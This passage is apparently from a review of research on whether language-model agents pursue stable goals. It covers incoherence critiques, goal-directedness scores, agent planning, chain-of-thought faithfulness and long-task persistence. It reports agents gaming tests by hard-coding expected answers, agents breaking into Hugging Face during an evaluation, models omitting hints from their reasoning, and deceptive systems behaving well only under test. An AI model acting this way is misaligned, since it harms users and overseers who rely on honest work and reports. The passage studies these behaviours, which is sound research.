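RobertM's other example is less persuasive. He imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, and asks why its huge "incoherence" should reassure anyone. Sohl-Dickstein replied that this would be a much better position to be in. Bias is the distance from the answer that people wanted, so a model that consistently pursued another aim would have a large bias, but only if the test included a situation where that aim led to a different answer. Sohl-Dickstein is right under that condition. A deceptive system could still give the wanted answers throughout a test and act differently later, a possibility that RobertM says the paper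 assumes away.

The result about reasoning length has a different weakness. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long chain of plausible reasoning can support more possible answers than a short one. If so, longer reasoning would accompany more varied answers in any model because of the questions themselves. Comparing answers to the same question does not rule out this explanation. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the main observation but objects that the measure combines failures with different causes and remedies.

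Hägele and colleagues also limit their claim. Their tasks had clear correct answers, and they believe the training objective matched what people wanted. Where it doesn't match, they expect systematic error to dominate as models become more capable. A very capable model could then reliably do what its training rewarded without doing what its developers intended.

### Whether models use their full ability

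A model may fail at a task because it lacks the skill or because it does not use the skill it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate these. They define goal-directedness as

(actual score − random score) / (score with full use of ability − random score),

so that a weak model doing its best scores 1 and a strong model acting at random scores 0.

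In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks. The blocks were 5 to 10 centimeters tall, and each measurement had a random error, so it helped to measure a block several times. The researchers first gave each model a block and asked only for its height. From the errors it made, they calculated how tall its towers would be if it measured equally well during the larger task. A tower of two random blocks is 15 centimeters tall on average. If a model's measuring skill would give it towers of 17 centimeters and it built towers of 16.5, its goal-directedness would be (16.5 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.75.

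Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was only a step toward building something. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and then continued without doing so. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full ability. Urging a model to "really go for it" helped, but it still fell well short of its potential. The models ranked in much the same order on four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a stable property of each model.

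The score measures goal-directedness only toward the goal in the instructions. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained the models to keep answers short or finish promptly, so a model that stopped measuring early might have been giving up height to finish sooner. A low score could therefore mean that a model had competing aims. The researchers also tested only block tasks, and they left out the models trained for long reasoning because these kept making up the results of their own actions.

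### What a written plan does

A language-model agent works in a loop. A program gives the model a goal as text and a list of tools. The model writes some reasoning, sometimes including a plan, and then requests an action, such as opening a file. The program carries out the request and adds the result to the text, and the model uses the updated text to choose its next step.

As with the robots of 2025, the user's request is an explicit goal. But the plan influences later steps only as part of the text the model reads, and no executive program carries it out line by line. This is closer to Suchman's account of plans as resources than to the way Shakey executed its plans, though the model may make little use of the plan.

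*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) compared planning in advance with acting step by step. It described 50 tasks in plain English, including stacking blocks, delivering packages and assigning hospital beds. A formal model of each task, with preconditions and effects much like those of STRIPS, checked every action. In one condition, the system had to write a complete plan. In the other, it acted one step at a time and could inspect the current state at any point, but an impossible action ended the attempt.

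All four models did worse in the second condition, even though an agent there could have written a complete plan first and then carried it out. The best result fell from 78% of the solvable tasks to 40%. The agents inspected the current state before only 7.3% of their actions, and an impossible action ended about two-thirds of their attempts at solvable tasks. The researchers suggest that the agents committed to one action at a time, without a complete plan and on the basis of beliefs they rarely checked. This differs from both Shakey, which planned before acting, and Pengi, which regularly looked at its surroundings.

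The agents also rarely recognized that a task was impossible, doing so in 32 of 360 attempts across both conditions. Adding a second model call to criticize each proposed action did not help, because the critic received the same text as the agent and could not inspect the state.

The researchers tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and smaller versions of each, all old by 2026. They deliberately excluded models trained for long reasoning and ran each configuration once. The study is good evidence that an agent can produce sensible-looking reasoning without keeping track of what it is doing, but not that current agents do so as often as the tested models did.

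Experiments on written reasoning in general also found a loose connection between a model's reasoning and its answers. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues cut models' reasoning short or inserted mistakes, then asked for the answer. The answer depended heavily on the written reasoning in some tasks and very little in others. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues added hints to questions. When a hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only about a quarter of the time. Both studies used questions with short answers, so they don't show how closely an agent follows a plan over hundreds of actions, but they give reason to doubt that a written plan fully explains why an agent acted.

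### Persistence on long tasks

Agents now finish long tasks much more often than one would expect if they never corrected their mistakes. If any error were fatal, an agent with a 99% chance of getting each step right would complete 300 steps only about 5% of the time. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, measures how long a task a model can complete half the time, with length defined as the time a skilled person needs. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) reported 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. A later correction lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. By May 2026, METR estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, though it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks.

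Such agents must be noticing and repairing many of their own errors, which counts against any general claim that behavior becomes random over long tasks. This doesn't contradict Hägele and colleagues' measurement, because an agent that fails half the time may still fail in a different way on each attempt. METR's figures also concern assigned goals, and an agent can pursue one for 16 hours without having any goal after the task ends.

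Cheating is more revealing, because the agent works toward something its user did not want. In a typical case, a model is supposed to repair a program but instead hard-codes the answers that the automatic tests expect. This does not meet Turner's definition of pursuing reward, though it looks like it. The model has found an unintended way to pass the tests it was given, and it might not have pursued a reward that came without any task.

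In August 2026, METR investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face during a security evaluation. It concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation was scored. An unwanted aim that comes from a single evaluation can therefore lead to serious harm, even if it does not last beyond that evaluation.

To show that a system had one stable objective, researchers would need to find it sacrificing success in one task for an outcome it also pursued in others. Good behavior would not settle the question either way. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that a system with the wrong objective may still be helpful because helpfulness serves that objective. The paper therefore combines behavioral tests with a search for goals inside the model.
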